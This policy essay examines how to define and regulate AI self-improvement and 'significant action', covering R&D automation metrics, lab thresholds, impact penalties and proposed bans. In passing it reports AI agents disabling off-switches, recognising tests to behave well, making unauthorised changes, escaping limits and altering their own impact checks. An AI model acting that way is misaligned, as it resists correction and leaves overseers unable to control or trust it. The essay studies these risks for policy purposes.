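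Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. An estimate like this requires a list of the tasks that make up the work. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes such a method for tracking automation, named after the US government's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. The estimate also depends on how one weights the tasks. If a researcher spends one day choosing a question and AI spends nine days answering it, AI has led 90% of the project by time, but arguably none of it if leading means choosing the question.

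Even a perfect measure of AI's share of research could mislead a regulator who sets a limit on it. A small company might break the limit by letting AI run nearly all its research and still make weaker models than everyone else. A leading company might stay well below the limit with AI doing a tenth of the work, even if that tenth included the discovery behind most of its progress.

### Letting Claude grade Claude

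Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26%, which is a problem even if the company is honest. The rater and the models it rates were trained similarly and probably make similar errors. If both tend to mistake a fluent plan for a good one, the rater will classify Claude as leading in cases where a person would not. Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% might also come from a change in the rater, if Anthropic used a newer model in August than in February.

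Models also seem to be weakest at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. It isn't clear how far this applies to rating research records, which offer more evidence to judge from. Anthropic's test of next steps is some evidence against a simple bias towards AI, because the Claude model that judged it preferred the human choice about 80% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

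The problem would get worse if a legal limit depended on the number. Anthropic now has commercial reasons to report a high figure, since it sells Claude as a capable researcher. Under a rule that restricted companies above 25%, it would have a reason to report a low one. It could also choose the rater and write the rater's instructions. Outsiders could check the ratings by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores. With 200 tasks and a true share of 26%, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, so the check could confirm a large rise but would be too imprecise to enforce a 25% limit. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures like this one. In the meantime, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that almost all the evidence about automated research comes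 from patchy, voluntary company releases.

### Measuring the speed-up

Measuring the speed of progress directly might make more sense if the worry is that capability will outrun testing, but progress can speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. People devised that training, and the models available at the time did little of the research, but a rule based on speed alone would have treated the speedup as self-improvement. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

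The same rule would miss a company that was short of chips and handed all its research to AI. Progress might continue at the old pace while the staff gradually stopped understanding it. The rule could also miss AI's contribution when research is getting harder. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI doubled it, the pace would stay the same.

Estimates of how much faster AI research has become depend heavily on the baseline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic had written in August that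 AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Both statements may be true, because METR's doubling is relative to an earlier period, while Anthropic's is relative to what today's pace would be if nobody used AI. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the increase METR found. Without AI, progress would then be running at 1.4 times the earlier rate, so AI would be making it about 1.4 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4). Progress in the earlier period was already nearly twice as fast as in 2023 on Epoch AI's index, so today's pace might be closer to four times that of 2023, if the two sets of measurements are comparable.

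Staff surveys don't settle the matter. In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate such gains. It also estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the gain it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its guess is that progress would double once AI made staff work about five times as fast. If that is right, a real fourfold gain would be almost enough to double progress, but on Anthropic's estimate it would be far too small. The two sides disagree about how much waiting for experiments holds back a faster researcher, and the same uncertainty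 makes an intelligence explosion so hard to predict.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written capability thresholds for self-improvement that combine the share of work AI can do with the speed of progress. They often revise the documents that set these thresholds, so each definition holds only as of its date.

| Developer and version | Threshold based on the work AI can do | Threshold based on speed | Change from the earlier version |
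|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower level: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Higher level: an agent better than human research scientists | Also the higher level: a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Self-improvement had been part of a wider category that also covered AI surviving and copying itself unaided |
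| Anthropic, March 2025 | Able to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year | The two had formed a single threshold |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Able to replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost | Progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast | Full automation had meant the whole research process, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

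Each of the three companies measures speed against a different period, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Thresholds based on jobs are also hard to apply, because AI rarely takes over a job all at once. It might do nine-tenths of an entry-level researcher's tasks and speed up the whole laboratory, but still fail at the rest.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. Each person counted for about six percentage points, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) called the survey weak evidence and objected that AI could speed up research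 substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

By Anthropic's next report, in August, the debate had shifted to speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Much of the evidence is secret, and METR says that it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to weigh it. If experts with unusual access can't tell whether a threshold has been crossed, it is not much use as an automatic trigger, though it may still be a good reason to investigate further.

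### What time horizons can and cannot show

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by testing what a model can do before the company puts it to work. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

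A model with a horizon of 27 hours still fails half the tasks of that length, and the tasks are cleaner than most people's jobs. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often read the graph of these results that way. The 27-hour figure is also not very precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) noted that METR's earlier set contained few very long tasks and that staff had often guessed how long a person would need for them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

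A more serious limitation for a rule about self-improvement is that long software tasks may not test the abilities that matter most. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a small piece of real research, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A limit on time horizons could therefore catch a model that programs very well but cannot work out what to investigate. It could also miss a model with a shorter horizon if a company divides research into small pieces and runs a very large number of copies of the model on them.

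### Banning a use

The remaining approach bans a particular model from a particular kind of work, as the waiting period does for new models. It doesn't require measuring AI's share, speed or ability. If the company keeps proper logs, an inspector can see which model did what, and when.

It is hard to define which research a restriction on self-improvement should cover. Amodei's proposal for the industry would apply regardless of what a company meant to achieve, so it would cover some safety research. For example, a better way of making models follow instructions helps keep them under control but also makes them more capable. Anthropic's own fourteen-day commitment is narrower and covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of later systems, so safety research would presumably be allowed. But if engineers asked the new model to speed up the arithmetic on the chips that serve customers,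 and then used the same code in the next training run, they would have helped build a more capable model without aiming to. An inspector could see from the logs what the model did, but would still have to decide what the engineers intended.

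## What counts as significant action in the world?

A rule about self-improving AI that acts on the world also needs a definition of acting. Developers could avoid having to define it by building AI that only answers questions. Researchers debated this idea years before companies began selling AI agents.

### AI that only answers

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined what they called an oracle AI, which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle with goals of its own can pursue them through its answers, and may choose an answer for its effect on the listener rather than its truth.

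In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a system with no goals. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike that route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking them would serve. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, as distinct from an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some objective, but a tool then explains the result to a user, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that in most software, programmers could leave out the step that carries out the action.

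Karnofsky thought tools could take part in self-improvement. A developer could produce a better tool by running an existing one through a process that stopped after a set number of rounds or at a set level of intelligence. That might comply with a rule against self-improving AI that acts in the world, though not with a rule against self-improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, described tool AIs as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Planning matters because a planner asked to cure a disease might propose something that no user could check, whereas a route planner chooses among roads that the driver could find on a map. One reader joked about this in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal. A programmer asks a tool for peace on earth, and the tool, which takes no action itself,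 reports that pressing Enter will achieve it. The programmer trusts the answer, and two years later only crickets are left.

### Answers that somebody carries out

Suppose a language model outputs a command to delete a file. If an engineer understands the command before typing it in, a person has checked the decision. An engineer who pastes it in without understanding it provides no real check, and neither does an agent's software, which does the same thing a few seconds faster. Whether an answer amounts to an action therefore depends on what happens to it next, which the developer may not know, since customers can write their own software to carry out a model's commands.

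Karnofsky's point that programmers can leave out the last step is weaker because other programmers can put it back, as readers told him at the time. He had already considered that people racing for power might build agents deliberately. He argued that such people would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them. His argument supports enforcing a restriction on agents, but it gives little reason to think that developers will stick to tools voluntarily.

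The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems limited to informing people, who then decide and act, would not stay that way. Agents are worth more to customers because they don't wait for a person at every step. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, since an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to give more computing power.

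Karnofsky and Gwern were both partly right. Language models became very capable while they still only answered questions, which fits Karnofsky's view that intelligence does not require agency. Companies then turned the models into agents, much as Gwern had predicted. A promise to build only tools would now require companies to withdraw products that people use every day, whereas in 2012 they would have had almost nothing to give up.

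### Putting a price on impact

A less drastic approach lets AI act but limits how much it changes. Researchers have tried to build such a limit into the score that a system receives in reinforcement learning. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward, in slightly simplified notation, as

total reward = r − β × d(s, b)

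Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world, and b is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The function d measures the distance between s and b, and the weight β sets how large the penalty for that distance is.

One example is an agent that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for breaking something and 1 point for walking round the vase. It will walk round the vase, but if its task is to make an omelette worth 50 points, it will still break the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would also protect the vase, but it would stop the agent from making the omelette.

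A regulator could use the same distance, d, without training anything, by calling an action significant whenever d exceeds some limit. That would require a definition of d that works outside a toy example.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, offered an ambitious one. Their formula is U = u − μR, where u is the AI's ordinary goal, μ is the weight and R is its impact. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. They describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If X means that the AI is switched on and V is one possible combination of all those values, then

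R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

An AI could hardly take over the world without making some combinations much more or less likely. The penalty R compares probabilities, so it does not count effects that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter goes on to swing an election. The AI incurs almost no penalty, because its choice of breakfast did not make either result noticeably more likely in advance.

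### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline for measuring an agent's impact is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested this baseline in gridworlds, small games in which an agent moves between squares. In one game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. With some of the penalties, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Eating is irreversible, and the agent was penalized for every departure from the starting state, including those that other people caused.

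Comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted solves that problem, because the customer would have eaten anyway, but it creates another. In a second game, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as impact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed.

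In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured an action's impact by comparing it with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that rescues a vase is penalized once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. But it may also gain nothing by undoing damage. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that could knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the likely breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

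Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for some jobs. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent judged against that outcome would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

### Counting lost options

The distance d causes separate difficulties. Suppose it measures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. The first irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with relative reachability:

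d = (1/N) × the sum, over all states x, of max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, and R(s, x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x. The formula gives the average loss of options compared with the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases counts for more than breaking one. It leaves out options the agent gains.

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing. The penalty for an action a in state s is

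penalty = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total score the agent could get on goal i if it took action a now and then did its best. The designer usually divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, so that the units don't matter, and multiplies it by a weight. The goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect, apparently because the same kinds of damage interfere with many different goals.

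This formula penalizes gains in the agent's options as well as losses, which matters when the agent has an off-switch. An agent that disables the switch keeps all its options, so a penalty only on losses gives it no reason to leave the switch on. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the versions that counted only losses disabled the switch. The full version, which had a perfect model of its small world, passed that test and four others. But the penalty also discourages useful change. Lindner and colleagues stress that impact can be good or neutral, and a formula that measures only the size of an impact doesn't separate beneficial changes, such as a cure, from harmful ones, such as an epidemic.

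These methods are hard to apply in a real company. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. Even 1,000 files that could each be in one of two folders have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with 302 digits. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from several overseers. This makes the penalty usable but leaves the overseers to decide what matters.

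### How far ahead to look

Some actions have no effect until much later, and the attainable-utility formula can miss them. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns one point per step while the agent stays switched on, and each step is worth 0.4% less than the last, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Staying on forever is worth 250 points. Somebody will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing now is worth 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore 1 point, although disabling it makes a difference of about 250 points.

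Turner and colleagues corrected this by simulating what would happen if the agent then did nothing for several more steps, up to the ninth. Krakovna and colleagues add up the effects over all future steps, but their method needs a perfect simulator of a predictable world, which nobody has for a laboratory whose next model may appear in six months.

Looking further ahead also creates a problem. Lindner and colleagues observe that in a chaotic environment almost any movement eventually changes something, such as the weather, and that more capable agents are better at foreseeing these changes. An agent penalised for all of them does nothing. The designer can lower the weight of the penalty until the agent starts to work, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting between inaction and danger. A designer might lower the weight a million times with no effect, and the next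 reduction might make the agent dangerous without it ever having been useful.

### A thousand files or one line of code

In an example with invented figures, an agent at an AI company can either move 1,000 files to a tidier folder or submit one line of code that makes training 5% more efficient. Either change is easy to undo. The company spends $1 billion a year on training, and its staff's time costs $100 an hour. Each employee will lose a minute for every moved file they have to look for, and will look for each file once.

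| Measure | Moving 1,000 files | Changing one line |
|---|---|---|
| Items changed | 1,000 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, counting only permanent losses | 0 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, for one auxiliary goal | about 1 point | 0.05 points |
| Effect over the next year | about $1,700 of lost time | about $50 million of extra training |

Moving the files is a thousand times as significant as changing the line if significance is measured by the number of items, but changing the line is about 30,000 times as significant if it is measured by later effect.

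The more sophisticated measures do little better than counting. Relative reachability assigns no penalty to either action, because the company can reverse both changes and the formula ignores gains. Attainable utility counts gains but ranks the two actions in the wrong order. For example, if an auxiliary goal earns a point for each step the files are in their old folder, moving them reduces its score by about one point, because the agent can put them back on the next step.

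Suppose a goal earns one point per step with the old training code and 1.05 with the new. If the agent submits the line now, the goal is worth 262.5 points. If it does nothing now and submits the line on the next step, the goal is worth 262.45. The penalty is the difference, 0.05 points. Never submitting the line would leave the goal at 250, so the improvement is worth 12.5 points. The formula misses nearly all of this because it assumes that an agent that does nothing now will pursue the goal as well as it can from the next step. Looking nine steps ahead would not help much, since the agent could still submit the line on the tenth.

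Improving an AI is a significant action, even though it looks small. The agent changes a few characters of code on the company's own computers, and an engineer may well have asked for the change. But the change affects the next model and whatever people do with it. Once the company has trained that model, restoring the old code won't remove the effect from it.

Small improvements also accumulate. If the agent finds one such line every month for two years, training becomes about 3.2 times as efficient, an increase of more than 220%. But a regulator that compares each change only with the previous day's code will see 24 changes of 5% each, which add up to only 120%. The total could be even harder to notice if 24 different agents each submitted one line. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as an unsolved problem with their approach, since many AIs that each have a low impact may together have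 a large one. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch.

Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about an AI that modifies itself, because the AI calculates its own penalty. If it changes the part that estimates probabilities, it may also change what counts as impact. They aren't fully convinced by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions were too, and a careless programming choice could stop it from doing so.

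A weakness of the example is that the $50 million measures extra training, which is not a harm. If the company used the efficiency to train the same model more cheaply, people outside the company would notice little. The effect on the world depends on decisions the company has not yet made, so no inspector could determine it from the line of code.

The example also creates a problem for a rule that applies only to AI that both improves itself and acts in the world. If every improvement counts as a significant action, the rule restricts all self-improvement, including a model that drafts training code for an engineer to check and run. A rule-writer could instead count only actions that directly affect something outside the developer's computers. That is easier to check, but it would allow the most consequential change in the example.

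### Lists of what an agent may do

Rules can name actions instead of measuring impact. The simplest such rule is a list of prohibitions, but its writers have to anticipate what an AI might try. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the entire internet. The list's writers can add that, but they have to keep adding to the list as the AI becomes more powerful. A list written before July 2026 might well have prohibited hacking without prohibiting agents in a test from leaving each other messages.

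A list of permissions treats anything outside it as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applied this idea to 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the items the user had authorised the agent to change, and a program compared that list with every change the agent made. For example, permission to move one meeting in a weekly series did not authorise the agent to cancel the series.

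Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs by 11 models. Their instructions told them to ask the user when a request was ambiguous, for example if the user wanted Alice's email about a plan forwarded and there were two such emails. In 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks, they changed something without asking first. The rate of unauthorised changes on the clearer tasks was 8.4%. Newer models have since replaced those tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so current rates may differ.

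These numbers measure disobedience, and the researchers say they don't measure harm. Forwarding the wrong email to a colleague counts the same as forwarding it to a competitor, except that changes visible outside the workplace get a label. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for harm in coding tasks. Frontier agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% safely. Its researchers designed the tasks to bring out accidents, so agents probably act much more safely in everyday work.

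Permission lists suit ordinary products, because a customer can decide what an agent may access or change and software can block the rest. They are much less useful for restraining a developer. An engineer who asks an agent to speed up training has authorised the code it writes to do so, so the agent stays within its permissions while the company builds a more capable model. For the list to restrain the company, someone outside it would have to write the list.

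### Limits on autonomy and planning

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face classify AI systems into five levels by how much control people hand over. At the first level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it decides which functions to run; and at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risk to people rises with each level, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

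"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Today's coding agents already write and run code, so whether they are fully autonomous depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. If almost any limit counts, nearly every product is semi-autonomous and a ban on fully autonomous agents prohibits very little. If an agent is fully autonomous whenever it could get past its limits, OpenAI's agents qualified, but nobody could be sure of that until they had escaped. The paper's levels of autonomy also rank systems by how much control they have rather than by the consequences of what they do, so a model at the lowest level can suggest a line of code that makes training 5% more efficient, while an agent at the highest level may only tidy files.

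In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, focused on long-term planning agents, which prefer one plan to another because they expect it to serve a goal better over a long period. Such an agent may have reason to gain resources and prevent people from stopping it, since both help with almost any goal. Testing the agent first, as is usual for dangerous products, may not reveal this, because a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

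This reasoning has gained support in one respect, because newer models show more signs of recognising tests. But the proposal doesn't specify how long "long-term" is or how capable a system must be to count as too capable. METR's time horizons may not be a good measure of long-term planning, because a model might finish a programming task that takes a person 27 hours without planning beyond the next few steps.

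It is also unclear whether the limit should apply to each run, each agent, or the whole system. A company can give a model short tasks and have it leave notes for the next session. The whole system can then pursue a goal for months even though no run lasts more than an hour. A limit on each agent's planning could also fail to cover what a group of agents does together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

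### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of AI that only answers questions, proposing a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would form theories to explain its observations and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The proposal goes further than Karnofsky's tool because the researchers don't assume that leaving out the step that carries out an action is enough to prevent agency. A system trained on the results of its own predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. For example, a forecast of a bank run can cause one, and the forecast would then be scored as correct.

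Two of their safeguards address this. One is a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. The other limits the system to counterfactual questions, for example about a world where nobody ever reads the answer. A forecast can't influence events in such a world, so a self-fulfilling one gives the system no advantage.

The paper sets out a research programme, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue it. By then companies were already selling agents. The researchers had partly planned for this, since one of the three uses they suggest for the Scientist AI is as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. Companies could adopt this without giving up their agents. But somebody would still have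 to define harm and decide how far ahead to look. If the estimate covered only the next hour, the guardrail would approve the 5% improvement every time.

Another suggested use is helping scientists with their research. The last is helping people build even smarter AI, which Bengio and colleagues consider especially dangerous to attempt with agents. They may be right that a system without goals would be a safer assistant, but it would still be taking part in self-improvement. If a Scientist AI suggested the line of code and an engineer submitted it, the training run would gain the same 5%.

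## What would the rules now proposed forbid?

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid having to define significant action. They limit how capable a model may become, or what part AI may take in research, whether or not the AI acts on the outside world. But they would differ greatly from one another in how they treat the line of code that makes training 5% more efficient.

### Banning a result or a method

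In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The prohibition would last at least until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build such AI safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

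The Statement restricts a result rather than a method, so a company could leave all its research to AI, provided that none of the models was superintelligent. But developers can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a company might find out only afterwards that it had broken the rule. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the Statement didn't detail how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

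In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers can calculate in advance whether a run would exceed this limit, which is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. This version of a ban on superintelligence would also stop companies from training models like those people already use, which some who signed the Statement may not have expected.

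Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, sent an open letter to governments and AI developers on September 14, 2026. According to Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), the letter says countries should press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. "Limit" leaves open how much could continue. Türk also wants governments to require reports of serious incidents, verify what models can do and make companies examine their effects on human rights, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Ten days after Türk's letter, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which two other organisations joined, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

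### Amodei's two outlines

Two days before Türk's letter, Amodei had published a three-step plan for pacing:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
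3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan describes how to reach a limit more than the limit itself. The figures came on November 30, in an outline for American legislation. Amodei based the outline on five principles, which *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes at length. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both release and internal use. Embedded evaluators would become mandatory. A waiting period would keep self-improvement below full automation, and a developer whose model reached certain capability thresholds could not train or deploy it without matching progress on safety and security.

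Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the outline, says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

On December 8, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a bill with a similar waiting period. It would also cap the share of a company's computing that goes to frontier AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, favour using both measures. They expect the cap to slow progress at once and the waiting period to matter more after AI has automated research. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral, but they also list many weaknesses in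 the bill.

| Proposal | Activity covered | Trigger | Duration | Exit condition | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | None; applies at once | Open-ended | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | All less capable AI |
| Amodei's three-step plan, September 2026 | Unchecked progress at the frontier | Agreement among companies, then governments | For negotiation | For negotiation | Training continues, at a slower pace |
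| Amodei's waiting period for law, November 2026 | Using a new model to make future frontier models more capable | Training a significantly more capable frontier model | 60 to 90 days at first; an agency may extend it | The time runs out | Other uses, older models, companies well behind the frontier |
| Amodei's capability thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deploying a model | Capability rises without matching safety and security | Open-ended | Safety and security catch up | Companies well behind the frontier |
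| Anthropic's own waiting period, November 2026 | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Training a model that advances the frontier | 14 days | The time runs out | Safety and security work, older models |
| Türk's call, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | None; applies at once | Open-ended | Research has made it safe | Whatever falls within the limit |
| California's SB 27, December 2026 | Share of computing spent on AI research; use of new models in it | April 1, 2027 for the cap; last change to a model's parameters for the wait | Blank in the bill | For the wait, the time runs out | Training, testing, serving customers, safety work, models below 10²⁵ operations |
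| Beijing red line, 2024 | AI copying or improving itself | Lack of human approval and assistance | Permanent | None | Work that people approve and assist |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ operations, for training | Possibly decades | Developers can build superintelligence safely | Existing models, smaller runs (with monitoring above 10²²) |
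| Howard's suggestion, June 2026 | Frontier AI work with the top-ranked model | Owning that model | While it leads | A rival overtakes it | Every other laboratory |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for tools for a slowdown | – | – | – | – |

Suppose an agent writes the line of code that makes training 5% more efficient. The Statement would not affect this unless the company was building superintelligence. The Beijing red line would allow it if an engineer approved the change and helped make it. The draft treaty would probably forbid the research even if a person wrote the line, because better training methods would let companies get around a limit on computation. The waiting periods would apply according to the age of the agent's model, so a model that finished training last week could not submit the line, but its predecessor could.

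### How the waiting period works

Amodei considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company, and he proposed a waiting period as a principled way to stop short of it. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future models more capable. The company could still test the model, sell access to it or use it to answer staff email. A qualified agency could later extend the period substantially.

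Anthropic adopted a weaker version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately. Parekh reports that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

A law would have to specify which earlier model a new one must be significantly more capable than. If regulators compared each model only with the one before it, a company could improve its models by 4% at a time and never reach a threshold of 10%. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests comparing each new model with the last one to complete the waiting period. The third improvement of 4% would then bring the total to about 12.5% and trigger a new waiting period.

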